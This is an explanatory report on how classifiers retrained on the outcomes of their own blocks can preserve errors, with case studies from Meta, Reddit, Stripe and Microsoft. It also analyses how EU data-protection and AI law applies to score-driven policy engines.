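| Adult income | 239.5 | 144.9 | 43.5 | 42.6 |

Exploring had a lower loss than the greedy learner in 37 of the 40 comparisons at the two cutoffs in the main results. The benefit ranged from almost nothing to a two-thirds reduction in loss, so one-sided labels don't always do much harm. The comparison somewhat favours exploring, because Jiang and colleagues tuned that method for each dataset, while the greedy learner has nothing to tune.

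### How a threshold can turn a tendency into a certainty

Training a classifier on its own verdicts can also exaggerate a real pattern in the data. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, give the example of photos of female healthcare workers, two thirds of whom are nurses and one third doctors. If nothing in the photos distinguishes the nurses from the doctors, a classifier that picks the more likely answer will label all of them nurses. Adding those labels to the next training set raises the share labeled as nurses above two thirds. A model that chose "nurse" at random two thirds of the time would mislabel more photos but keep the proportion right.

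A rule with a threshold turns a score into a single decision, as a classifier does when it picks the likelier answer. Suppose 1,000 similar messages each score 0.85, and 850 of them are abusive. The engine blocks all 1,000. If nobody appeals and the shop labels them all as violations, the next classifier will score such messages close to 1. If the shop later raises the threshold to 0.9 to reduce wrongful blocks, the engine will still block these messages, though it would have let them through with the old classifier.

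Taori and Hashimoto prove a limit on how far the bias can grow. If each round adds m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the current model, then

total bias ≤ ((m + k) / m) · δ

Here δ is the largest bias that a single round of training adds to any bias already in its training data, and the proof assumes that δ doesn't increase as the dataset grows. The bias can reach at most 5δ if models supply 80% of the new labels, and at most 2δ if they supply half.

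In an experiment with small images, half of which showed dogs, δ was small. After 90 rounds in which models supplied 80% of the new labels, the share of images that the model classified as dogs had risen by 0.8 percentage points. When models supplied half the new labels, it rose by 0.3 points. The models also became more accurate because they had more data.

The result was worse for photos of activities where 70% of the people were labelled female. The first model already predicted "female" 90% of the time, so δ was about 20 points and the formula gave no useful limit. After 16 rounds, that share had risen to 97% when models supplied 80% of the new labels and 95% when they supplied half. Most of the distortion was therefore present before any feedback, which added only five to seven points. An operator can look for this kind of distortion before starting the loop by checking whether the first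 model flags a larger share of messages than were flagged in its training data.

Feedback can also lower a measure. In a third experiment, models completed sentences from RealToxicityPrompts. When they searched for the most likely text, the share of toxic completions fell from 14.5% to about 11.5% over 13 rounds, while the average number of quotation marks, a sign of repetitive text, rose from 2.5 to 5.7. When the models drew words at random according to their probabilities, toxicity didn't change and quotation marks rose only from 0.4 to 0.6.

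### When the classifier changes what people write

The photo experiments assume that people keep posting the same kinds of photo. But users often react to moderation, for example by rewording their messages or leaving the service. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) introduced a general theory of models that change the data they are later trained on. In one of its examples, a bank charges a borrower more interest because its model predicts a default, and the higher interest makes a default more likely.

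They describe retraining as a procedure called repeated risk minimization:

θₜ₊₁ = argmin_θ E[ ℓ(z; θ) ], with z drawn from P(θₜ)

θₜ stands for the parameters of the model in use in round t, P(θₜ) is the distribution of data that appears while it is in use, z is one example with its label, and ℓ is the loss, which measures how wrong a model is on that example. The formula picks the new model with the lowest average loss on the data produced under the old one.

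Repeating this leads to a single stable model, which retraining no longer changes, if

ε < γ / β

- **ε** (sensitivity) limits how much the data can change when the model does. If the parameters move by a distance of 1, the data distribution moves by at most ε.
- **γ** (strong convexity) measures how steeply the loss curves upwards as the parameters move away from their best values.
- **β** (smoothness) limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the data or the parameters change.

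Each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to less than a thousandth of what it was. If it is 1 or more, retraining may never settle. For example, spammers might use the phrase "free gift" only when the classifier allows it. Once the classifier blocks the phrase, they drop it, and the next round of data contains only harmless uses. The retrained classifier then allows the phrase, and spammers start using it again.

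The theorem doesn't apply directly to most modern classifiers, because a neural network's loss isn't convex in its parameters. Retraining these classifiers may still succeed, but the condition can't guarantee it.

#### A stable model can still be a bad one

A stable model is the best fit to the data it helped to create, but another model can have lower error on the data that it would itself help to create. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose chance of heads depends partly on the prediction. With one choice of numbers, the stable model predicts a 75% chance of heads for one type of coin, and heads come up 75% of the time. Another model predicts 83% when the true share is 77%, yet its average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188) because its predictions push the outcomes further from 50–50, which makes them easier to predict.

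Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, distinguish "learning" the existing pattern from "steering" people towards one that is easier to predict. A toxicity classifier could lower its measured error through steering, by driving away users whose messages are hard to judge. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data collected under a stable model never contradicts it.

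*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports a simulation in which a recommendation system started with an unbiased model. Each positive decision raised the chance of a positive outcome by 20%, and each negative decision lowered it by 20%. Retraining settled after about 10,000 steps, with average errors of about 0.2 for one group and −0.2 for the other. The final model predicted the observed outcomes, but those outcomes no longer matched what users would have preferred without its influence.

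#### Stability with missing labels

The convergence condition also assumes that the operator sees everyone's outcome. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that missing labels can make retraining fail even when people don't react to the model (ε = 0).

In their example, everyone deserves acceptance, but the model can only rate a 10% minority higher than the other 90%, or rate both groups the same. When trained on everyone's labels, the model does best by rating both the same. If the operator trains only on accepted people, the data contains only the minority, all of whom deserve acceptance. Training therefore raises their rating as far as the model allows, which lowers everyone else's. If the model's parameter can go up to 3, the other 90% get a predicted 5% chance of deserving acceptance.

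The proposed remedy is to keep the rejected cases in the training data and assume nearly the worst about their missing labels, within a range the operator considers plausible. The error depends on how many cases lack labels and how wide the range is. In simulated lending, a classifier trained this way performed nearly as well as one trained with every label. An operator who knows nothing about its blocked messages has to use a range from 0 to 1, which makes the guarantee weak.

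### What survives repeated retraining

Strong feedback doesn't always drown out the truth. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies labels that depend partly on the current model and partly on something the model can't change, such as how abusive a message really is. In this simplified form, q(x) is that unchanging quality and fₜ(x) is the current score:

average label for x = u·q(x) + w·fₜ(x)

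The weights u and w show how much each part matters. If the operator trains with a penalty λ that discourages large scores, the next score is

fₜ₊₁(x) = (u·q(x) + w·fₜ(x)) / (1 + λ)

Suppose the label is 10% real quality and 90% the classifier's influence (w = 0.9), with no penalty (λ = 0). If a harmless message (q = 0) starts with a score of 0.9, its score falls to 0.73 after two rounds of retraining and below 0.1 after 21. The score falls because each round's label partly reflects the message's real quality, which reduces the effect of the starting score. If w is 1 or more, the scores converge only with a large enough λ.

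The scores converge to q(x) multiplied by u / (1 + λ − w). Hardt concludes that retraining preserves the ranking of messages but may not preserve their absolute scores. The ranking is enough for a website that sorts videos by quality, but a policy engine compares each score with a fixed number. With u at 0.1, w at 0.9 and a penalty λ of 0.5, a very abusive message with a true value q(x) of 0.9 ends up with a score of 0.15, and a rule that blocks above 0.8 lets it through. In theory, the operator can calculate the classifier's influence from three successive models and rescale the scores. In this example, multiplying by six would restore the score to 0.9.

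Even the ranking can change if the classifier influences some labels more than others. For example, a second kind of message might have labels that depend equally on its true value and on the classifier. With the same penalty, one with a true value of 0.6 would score 0.30, twice the score of the more abusive message.

The result also requires that labels change gradually with the score and that every kind of message keep appearing with a label. A blocking rule can break both conditions. In the appeals example, group B's messages get an average label of 0.97 whether they scored 0.81 or 0.99, so retraining doesn't gradually bring their scores below the threshold. If nobody appealed, the labels for blocked messages would contain no independent information.

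### When retraining corrects errors

Retraining works best on mistakes that people can see and report. If the engine allows an abusive message, the recipient may report it, and a reviewer can add a correct label. Appeals can also lead to correct labels for wrongful blocks, as they did for group A.

Labels that don't depend on the classifier also help, even in small numbers. Hardt calculates the effect for language models trained partly on their own output, and the same arithmetic applies to a classifier that chooses its labels at random in proportion to its scores. If people supply 10% of the labels in each new training set, the distance from the truth halves about every seven rounds. If the operator keeps all the old data and people supply 10% of the new labels, halving that distance eventually takes about a thousand times as many rounds as the system has already run. An operator will therefore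 correct mistakes faster by replacing old machine-made labels than by keeping them and adding new ones.

Another way to get missing labels is to explore, which means accepting some cases that the classifier would reject. In *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback*, Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis (2024) limit exploration so that the expected share of wrong acceptances stays below a chosen level. They tested this on income data for about 251,000 people in California, 93% of them white and 7% Black, starting from a deliberately biased set of past decisions. With a limit of 15%, their method earned an average of $74,100 per round, compared with $75,700 for an ideal classifier that had everyone's outcome. Among people who deserved acceptance, the two groups' chances of being accepted differed by 6 percentage points, compared with 11 for a classifier that had a fairness constraint but didn't explore.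 The reported standard errors were 4 and 8 points, so the improvement in fairness is uncertain.

An engine could get similar information by releasing a small random sample of blocked messages, though this would be hard to justify for dangerous actions. Labelling blocked cases without carrying them out is safer. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a defence for AI agents in which a stronger model labels real interactions without access to the guardrail's decisions. An independent check then resolves disagreements between the two and reviews a sample of cases where they agreed, since both could make the same mistake. The developers mostly use the results to refine a human-readable list of permitted intents, and seldom retrain the classifier.

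*LiSA* (2026) also avoids repeated retraining by keeping its base guardrail fixed and storing users' corrections in a separate memory, which it updates periodically. The system applies a broad lesson only when enough reports support it, and uses narrower rules where similar cases have received conflicting labels. This limits the damage from a few bad reports, but the memory still depends on what users choose to report, so customers like those in group B would probably get few corrections.

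## What enforcement and appeal records show about the loop

In theory, a classifier that learns only from the outcomes its own blocks leave behind can preserve its mistakes. To show this in a deployed system, we would need three kinds of record: what became of the blocked cases, whether those outcomes entered the training data, and how the retrained classifier then treated similar cases. Social media platforms, payment companies and sign-in services publish a lot about the first and a little about the second. A few engineers have described what they saw after retraining, but without giving numbers.

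### An image that stayed banned after 210 successful appeals

In September 2020, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of the national police crest, redrawn to show three officers beating a person on the ground. Meta removed it 16 months later. According to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a reviewer had mistakenly added the image to a bank of content linked to criminal organisations. The Board reviews Meta's moderation decisions, and its rulings on individual posts bind the company.

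Meta converts each image in the bank into a string of data called a hash and looks for other images that match it, so the bank isn't a trained classifier. A match triggers the action Meta has set for that bank, which in this case was removal. Meta could therefore have corrected the mistake by deleting one entry.

Users appealed 215 of the removals, and reviewers restored 210 of the posts, but the image stayed in the bank. In the formula D(x) = R(a(x), s(x)), each successful appeal overrode the verdict D for one post and left s unchanged. The appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers around the time Meta removed this user's post. Nobody had acted on the alert by the time the Board took up the case a month later, and Meta reversed the remaining removals and their penalties only after that.

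The five failed appeals concerned the same image as the 210 that succeeded. One of the five came from the user whose case reached the Board. The reviewer upheld that removal but cited a different policy, which Meta later admitted was also wrong. If Meta had used all 215 appeal decisions as training labels, about 2% of the labels would have been false. The posts that nobody appealed might have done more damage to the training data, but Meta barred the Board from publishing the total number of removals.

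The Board recommended a fresh review, with a time limit, when many appeals against a banked image succeed. Meta replied in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* that it was starting to test a "hygiene sweep" that uses appeals to find the causes of false positives.

### Breast cancer posts and random audits

In an earlier case, the mistake came from automated detection. Meta's systems removed an Instagram post that showed nudity to raise awareness of breast cancer symptoms. Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* confirms that the written policy already had an exception for this purpose, so rewriting the policy wouldn't have prevented the removal. The Board overturned the removal in January 2021. Meta agreed that it could do more to stop its machine learning models from removing permitted nudity.

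The Oversight Board asked Meta to tell users when automation had moderated their posts and to get better at recognising images with overlaid text. It also recommended continuous audits of "a statistically representative sample of automated content removal decisions", and quoted that recommendation in a later case about breast self-examination.

A random audit includes people who don't appeal. The shop wrongly blocked 1,000 of 10,000 messages from each of two groups, but restored 300 for group A and only 30 for group B. If reviewers checked 500 randomly chosen blocks from each group and judged them correctly, they would expect to find about 50 mistakes in each sample. The audit would then put each group's error rate at roughly 10%, give or take 2.6 percentage points.

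Meta has since written in its *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) that it regularly audits random samples of decisions by its algorithms and reviewers. It also describes part of the loop, in which reviewers mark which policy each item violates and Meta trains its classifiers on those labels. Appeals affect the classifiers less directly. Meta monitors how many users appeal and how many win, and if the numbers look unusual, engineers may retire the classifier or have people label a sample of its recent decisions. Some restored posts probably also become training examples, but this is an inference.

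### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish figures on removals and appeals. The table shows Meta's figures for ordinary Facebook posts in the EU from January to June 2025, with the rates calculated from its counts.

| Reason for removal | Removals | Complaints per 100 removals | Share of complaints that succeeded | Restored per 100 removals |
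|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 1,577,212 | 2.6 | 94% | 2.5 |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 13.7 | 55% | 7.6 |
| Spam | 10,943,611 | 3.6 | 27% | 1.0 |
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 21.4 | 12% | 2.5 |
| All reasons | 23,800,120 | 9.5 | 35% | 3.3 |

The rates are approximate, because some complaints and restorations concern earlier removals. Complaints about Meta's cybersecurity decisions succeeded eight times as often as complaints about its hateful conduct decisions, but successful complaints made up the same share of all removals in both categories. Neither column gives the error rate, because nobody knows how many of the unappealed removals were wrong.

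Suppose reviewers always judge appeals correctly. Let e be the share of removals that are wrong, w the share of wrongly treated users who appeal, and r the share of rightly treated users who appeal. Then

reversal rate = e·w / (e·w + (1 − e)·r)

The reversal rate on appeal can change even when the classifier's accuracy does not. If 5% of removals are wrong and 40% of the wrongly treated users appeal, the reversal rate is 51% when 2% of the other users appeal and 9.5% when 20% of them do.

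Real reviewers also make mistakes and sometimes restore posts for reasons other than a mistaken removal. Meta acknowledges that "not all restores are errors and not all errors are restored", but uses the share of automated removals that it later reverses as a rough indicator of accuracy. For Facebook posts, that share ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, and was 10.7% in English and 23.1% in Italian. The classifiers may be worse at Italian, or Italian speakers may appeal more often. An operator would need to label a random sample in each language to find out which.

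Meta's overall figure for Facebook and Instagram combined was 4.1%, lower than the figure for any single language on Facebook, so the two sets of figures must cover different decisions. The 4.1% alone makes the system's treatment of posts look much better than the figures for individual languages do.

The choice of denominator matters even more in Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Meta found that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content people produced in a quarter. People produced hundreds of billions of items, so if the total was 200 billion, Meta could have wrongly removed almost 200 million. The figure doesn't show what share of removals were wrong. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* does give a share of removals, reporting that 97.6% of TikTok's automated removals in the EU in the second half of 2025 were later confirmed as accurate. If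 TikTok counts a removal as accurate whenever nobody overturned it, this figure, like Meta's, leaves out mistakes that nobody caught.

Changes in how people apply the labels can also look like changes in the content. Meta reported that nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%, and attributed the apparent rise to better reviewer training and new review procedures. A classifier trained on labels from both periods would learn from two different labeling standards.

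#### Who brings the case and who judges it

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms, which reversed 30% of them. Users can also go to an independent dispute body. In the first half of 2025, these bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Few users take a dispute that far, and those who do may have stronger cases, so the higher figure doesn't show that the platforms judged most appeals badly.

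Some of these reversals involve no judgement about the post. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the dispute bodies, overturned the platform's decision in more than three quarters of its early rulings. Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* reports that this figure includes default rulings for the user, made when the platform sent no content. Appeals Centre Europe says platforms still fail to supply the content in the vast majority of disputes over suspended accounts. If a company used a default ruling as a training label, the label would reflect only the company's failure to send the content.

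Most of these records concern wrongful blocks. For missed violations, Euronews (2026) reports that the Centre reviewed 1,400 decisions to leave up posts that users had reported as hate speech, and disagreed with 70% of them. When people who had reported ordinary posts asked Facebook to look again, it removed only 9.8% of those posts. The two figures cover different platforms and kinds of content, so they can't be compared directly. But they suggest that an operator who retrains on reviewed complaints will get very different labels depending on which complaints it uses and who reviews them.

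### How a five-minute form changed who appealed

A platform can change its reversal rate without changing any of its original decisions. *AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023) reports a four-month experiment in r/pics, a Reddit community with over 29 million members. Volunteer moderators, not a classifier, had banned the users in the experiment, and no retraining was involved, so it shows only how the appeal process affects the record.

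The researchers took 880 banned users who had appealed and randomly assigned each to one of two processes. In the usual process, moderators saw the appeal immediately. In the other, a bot first asked the user to fill in a form, and moderators saw the appeal only if the user finished it. The form asked users to describe what they had done, say how they might behave differently, explain the rule in their own words, and pick which of five sample comments the community should allow. It typically took just under five minutes.

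| | Usual process | Added form |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals submitted | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals that moderators saw | 438 | 131 |
| Appeals granted | 48 | 42 |
| Granted, as a share of appeals seen | 11% | 32% |

The success rate among the appeals that moderators saw nearly tripled. The bans were presumably about as justified in one group as in the other, because the form was assigned at random. Anyone who used the success rate to estimate the moderators' errors would wrongly conclude that the bans in the second group were much less justified.

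The form mostly discouraged people whose appeals would have failed. The researchers trained a simple model on 6,543 earlier appeals to predict success from a user's first message. Users with a higher predicted chance of success were more likely to finish the form. Only 5 of 57 users whose first message was toxic finished it, compared with about a third of the others. They labelled toxicity using Perspective API with a threshold of 0.7, and note that the API tends to mislabel users who quote their own earlier insults to apologise for them.

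It's less certain that the form kept nobody from getting a fair hearing. Few appeals succeeded, so the results are compatible with anything from about 40% fewer successful appeals to about 28% more. The researchers also didn't collect data on who gave up, and they note that people whose first language isn't English may have found the form harder. If so, added steps would produce the pattern that hurt the shop's group B.

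The moderators' reasons for granting appeals raise another problem for retraining. One explained that a user who understood the guidelines and promised to follow them had done enough to be unbanned. The moderator forgave the user without finding that the ban was a mistake. If a company labelled the original comment "acceptable" because the appeal succeeded, it would teach its classifier to allow comments that break the rules.

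### Stripe's random release of suspicious payments

Stripe, a payments company, had the problem of missing outcomes in its fraud system, Radar. Radar combines a rules engine with a model that scores every payment. A merchant's rule might block payments over $100, while the model's score determines a default action. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* (2018), Manapat, then a manager at Stripe, explained how the company evaluated and retrained the model.

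Cardholders label fraud independently of the classifier when they dispute a charge, usually within a couple of months. But they can't dispute a payment that Stripe blocked, so blocked payments don't get this label. Manapat described a model that blocked payments scoring above 50, and a second one trained a year later with the same features and algorithm on the same amount of data. The second model did much worse, both in testing and in use. Fraudsters had adapted, but he didn't think this could explain such a large drop. The first model had blocked the fraud it recognised, so the second had few labelled examples of it to learn from.

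This is one of the few accounts of a deployed classifier getting worse because of its own blocks. Manapat gave no figures for the decline and told the story partly as a teaching example. The model became worse at recognising fraud, whereas the shop's retrained classifier kept blocking harmless messages.

#### Making the released payments count

The remedy is to let through a small random share of the suspicious payments and see how many are fraud. In Manapat's made-up example, 900,000 of a million payments score below 50, and 10,000 of those are fraud. The other 100,000 score above 50. Stripe lets through 5% of them, or 5,000, of which 4,000 are fraud.

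Each released payment stands for 20 similar ones, so the 4,000 frauds represent about 80,000. About 80% of the payments the model would block are fraudulent, and it catches about 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%. Stripe gives the released payments the same weight of 20 in retraining. Without the weights, the new model would train on only 4,000 high-scoring frauds alongside the 10,000 low-scoring ones, and would learn a badly distorted picture of fraud.

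Releasing every suspicious payment at the same rate wastes money, because a payment that scores 100 is almost certainly fraud. Manapat recommended releasing many payments just above the threshold and very few at the top. If p is the chance of releasing a payment with a particular score, each one released gets the weight

weight = 1 / p

He illustrated this with four payments whose outcomes Stripe could see. A legitimate payment scored 10 and a fraudulent one 45, and both have a weight of 1 because Stripe always allows such scores. A fraudulent payment that scored 65 had a 20% chance of release, so it counts as 5. A legitimate one that scored between 50 and 62 counts as 4. From these weights, Stripe can estimate the results of rules it has never used:

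| Block above | Share of blocks that would be correct | Share of fraud blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6 of 10 (60%) | 6 of 6 (100%) |
| 50 | 5 of 9 (56%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| 62 | 5 of 5 (100%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |

Four payments are far too few for a real decision, but the same calculation works with millions. AgentCore's LOG_ONLY mode gives similar information without weights, but random release also works for a rule that is already blocking.

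Large weights can make the estimates unstable. If Stripe releases one in 10,000 of the payments that score 100, each released payment counts as 10,000. Stripe's running estimates jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the 90-day window. Attempts by the same fraudster also aren't independent, so Manapat advised releasing or blocking a whole checkout session together. The method costs money too, since Stripe knowingly lets some fraud through.

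Current documents show that Radar still acts on a learned score, but they don't show whether Stripe still releases payments this way. According to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, Radar blocks high-risk payments by default, and a merchant can put a wrongly blocked one on an allow list to prevent later blocks. The model may also learn from these lists, but that is only an inference. Stripe's *How we built it* reports that Radar wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments and that about 1 payment in 1,000 is fraudulent. At those rates, about half of Radar's blocks would be wrong even if it caught every fraudulent payment.

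### Sign-in checks that produce their own labels

Microsoft Entra ID Protection estimates the risk that someone other than the account's owner is signing in. Microsoft says that machine learning algorithms rate the risk as low, medium or high, and that customers write policies that act on the rating. For example, a policy can block a high-risk sign-in or require a second proof of identity, such as a code from the user's phone.

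*Enhanced AI for account compromise prevention* (Puertas Calvo, 2020) describes a Microsoft system in which outcomes feed into training. The model scores sign-ins, analysts label some of them by hand, customers add feedback, and Microsoft automatically trains and deploys a new model. At the time, the system scored 30 billion sign-ins a day. A redesigned version caught more attacks with fewer false alarms, but Microsoft had also given it more features, so the improvement doesn't show how much the feedback helped.

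Administrators who review sign-in alerts can give more precise feedback than a successful appeal does. According to Microsoft, administrators confirm a sign-in as safe if the alert was wrong, and dismiss the risk if the alert was right but the activity was harmless, such as a planned security test. Only confirming a sign-in as safe signals that the system should stop treating similar sign-ins as risky. With similar options, the r/pics moderators could have recorded that a ban was correct even though they had forgiven the user.

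The labels are accurate only if administrators understand what each button means. An older Microsoft FAQ, *Dismiss user risk known issues*, told administrators to dismiss the risk if they believed the user's account was not compromised. Anyone who followed this advice would have marked false alarms with an option that now means the alert was correct.

The FAQ also warned that confirming a sign-in as safe might not prevent similar alerts. It instead recommended a policy that asks for a second proof of identity. A user who passes the check gets in and helps train the system on their normal behaviour. Like Stripe's random release, this produces outcomes for cases the engine might otherwise have blocked, but without knowingly letting an attacker in. The label can still be wrong if a user approves a prompt that an attacker triggered, and Microsoft warns that frequent prompts can increase the chance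 of a phishing attack.

Microsoft is extending the system to AI agents. Its documentation describes assigning agents risk levels based on signs such as a sudden burst of sign-ins or attempts to reach unfamiliar resources, and policies that block risky agents. Here too, it says, administrators can confirm an agent as compromised or safe, or dismiss the risk. Puertas Calvo's account of retraining predates this feature, so we can only infer that feedback about agents also trains the model. Agents also sign in without a person present to pass a second check, so if the engine blocks an agent that has started a new but legitimate task, an administrator has to notice and correct the mistake.

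### Testing a classifier against labels it didn't produce

A company that retrains on its own outcomes also has to check whether the new version is better. In a 2026 engineering post, Meta describes a system that labels internal data so that privacy rules can be applied to it. A field called "age" might hold a person's age, which needs protection, or the number of seconds before a temporary file expires. Fixed rules handle about 85% of cases, and a language model classifies the rest.

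Meta's engineers once measured a change to the classifier against labels the same model had produced earlier, and it seemed to be an improvement. But they found, using a fixed set of human-reviewed labels, that the classifier had moved away from what the policy intended. The post doesn't give the size of the error, but the case is clear evidence that a deployed system can seem to improve when measured against its own records while it is getting worse.

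Meta now keeps the two processes separate. One builds a set of human-reviewed labels and keeps the old version whenever a label changes. The other adjusts the classifier and proposes new rules, and engineers judge its results only against the reviewed set. The model's own labels can enter that set only if a person approves them. A different, larger model also checks samples of the classifier's decisions using three sets of instructions, and the system can freeze further changes if quality falls for two rounds in a row.

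The engineers also hide any existing privacy label from the model before it classifies a field, since the model could otherwise copy it. They apply the same restriction to rules that the system derives from the model's decisions. An operator who retrains a toxicity classifier could similarly hide the engine's earlier verdict from reviewers. A reviewer who knows that the engine blocked a message may be more inclined to call it abusive, and the new label would then partly repeat the engine's verdict.

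## How European law treats a score that a rule acts on

When a fixed rule acts on a learned score, the company that supplies the score can argue that someone else made the decision. The EU's highest court rejected that argument in a case about credit scores in December 2023. The EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act also cover some policy engines, although the AI Act's duty on feedback loops won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Unless the text of these laws or a judgment directly settles how they apply to an AI policy engine, the answer depends on analogy and is open to dispute.

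### SCHUFA and the missing explanation

SCHUFA, a German company, calculates how likely people are to repay loans and supplies the scores to banks and other businesses. After a lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ, she asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and told it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, calling them trade secrets. It added that its business partners made the decisions. The data protection authority in Hesse rejected her complaint, and she went to court in Wiesbaden.

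The case depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them similarly significantly. The Wiesbaden court asked whether calculating the score was itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation, and nobody disputed that it was automated. To show that the score had a significant effect, they relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

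The judges also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score, and the bank generally couldn't, because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates it.

The GDPR therefore prohibits this kind of scoring unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must have safeguards, such as a way to contest the result. The Court of Justice left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring.

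Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling depends on a factual finding about how banks use the score. The same score might count as a decision at a bank that refuses everyone below a cut-off, but not at one that weighs it among many other factors.

### From a refused loan to a blocked action

In the formula D(x) = R(a(x), s(x)), the judges treated the score s as the decision because the rule R followed it so closely. A policy engine can follow a score more closely than a bank does. Jinno's AgentCore rule blocked every message that scored above 0.2 for violence. By analogy, such an engine "draws strongly" on the score. The analogy is weaker if other conditions usually determine the outcome first, as when the shop's engine blocks a $500 refund because of the amount.

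The other conditions in Article 22 exclude much of what policy engines do. Stopping an agent from deleting a log file may not affect any person, in which case it is settled that Article 22 doesn't apply. A customer whose message the engine blocks can often reword it and try again, which is hard to compare with being refused a loan. An engine that closes accounts or rejects job applications is much closer to the GDPR's examples, which include recruitment without human involvement and automatic refusal of online credit. It is disputed whether a particular block is significant enough for Article 22 to apply.

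SCHUFA predicted how a named person would behave, whereas a violence score describes a piece of text. The analogy to SCHUFA is closer for Microsoft's sign-in risk ratings, or for a platform that adds up a player's toxicity scores to decide whether to ban them. Article 22 covers automated processing "including profiling", so a score may not have to be a profile of someone to be covered, but the SCHUFA ruling is only about credit scores.

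Article 22 may still apply when doubtful cases are sent to a person. A block isn't solely automated if the reviewer really decides, but if reviewers almost always follow the score, a user could argue from the SCHUFA judgment that the score was the decision. Wang and colleagues' concern that people approve agents' requests without thinking would support that argument.

If an operator runs its own classifier and its automated block significantly affects someone, Article 22 applies to the operator without relying on the SCHUFA judgment. Responsibility is harder to assign when a vendor supplies the score. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* interprets the judgment as extending Article 22 to service providers that generate scores. However, the Wiesbaden court asked about one "controller" passing a score to another. A controller is a company that determines why and how it uses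 personal data, and a cloud service that scores text only on its customer's instructions may not be one. It is therefore disputed whether Amazon or Google makes a decision when another company's rule acts on their scores.

### What a person can ask to have explained

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the kind of explanation that OQ did not receive. A mobile phone company refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit too weak. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and sent her a score that suggested very good credit. It claimed that it could withhold the rest as a trade secret.

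An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought CK needed the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice instead held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated decision works and of its result. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a form the person can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough.

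The judges suggested it might be enough to tell the person how much the result would have changed if their data had been different. If a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria can't keep a general rule that denies people access to information that would reveal trade secrets.

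If an engine's block counts as an Article 22 decision, showing the user the rule "block above 0.2" probably wouldn't be enough, because that explains the rule but not why the message scored 0.21. Publishing the classifier's parameters would help the user even less than a formula would.

An explanation based on changes to the input looks more promising. In the kettle example, hiding the word "useless" lowered the abusiveness score from 0.21 to 0.07, so the operator could say that the reply would have passed without that word. This resembles what the judges suggested, but they were discussing personal facts, such as those behind a credit score. Whether a change of wording would satisfy them is disputed. Experiments also show that such explanations can leave the cause of a wrong score unclear.

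The word "actually" could also cause trouble for operators that use a classifier that changes over time. Perspective's customers couldn't call its earlier versions, so to explain an old ban properly, a platform might have needed to score altered versions of the message when it issued the ban and save the results.

### Which engines are AI systems

The AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The system "may" adapt after deployment. Recital 12, part of the introductory text that helps courts interpret the Act, excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

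The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain that the word "may" in the definition makes adaptiveness optional. A classifier not retrained since its release can therefore still be an AI system, and the guidelines give a spam filter trained on labelled emails as an example. They exclude software that only follows fixed, human-written instructions, such as a database search for everyone who bought a product last month. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

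The exclusion is not entirely clear, because Recital 12 also counts "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" as AI techniques. The Commission's examples of these include expert systems and deductive engines, whose rules often come from people. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) criticises the guidelines for making this contradiction worse. The table applies the guidelines to components of policy engines.

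| Component | Is it an AI system? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A $200 cap that reads the amount of a refund | No, it resembles a database filter | Settled |
| A frozen neural network trained on labelled comments | Yes, it resembles the spam filter | Settled |
| Hand-written text patterns with weights set by hand | Probably not, because the guidelines exclude classical heuristics | Argued |
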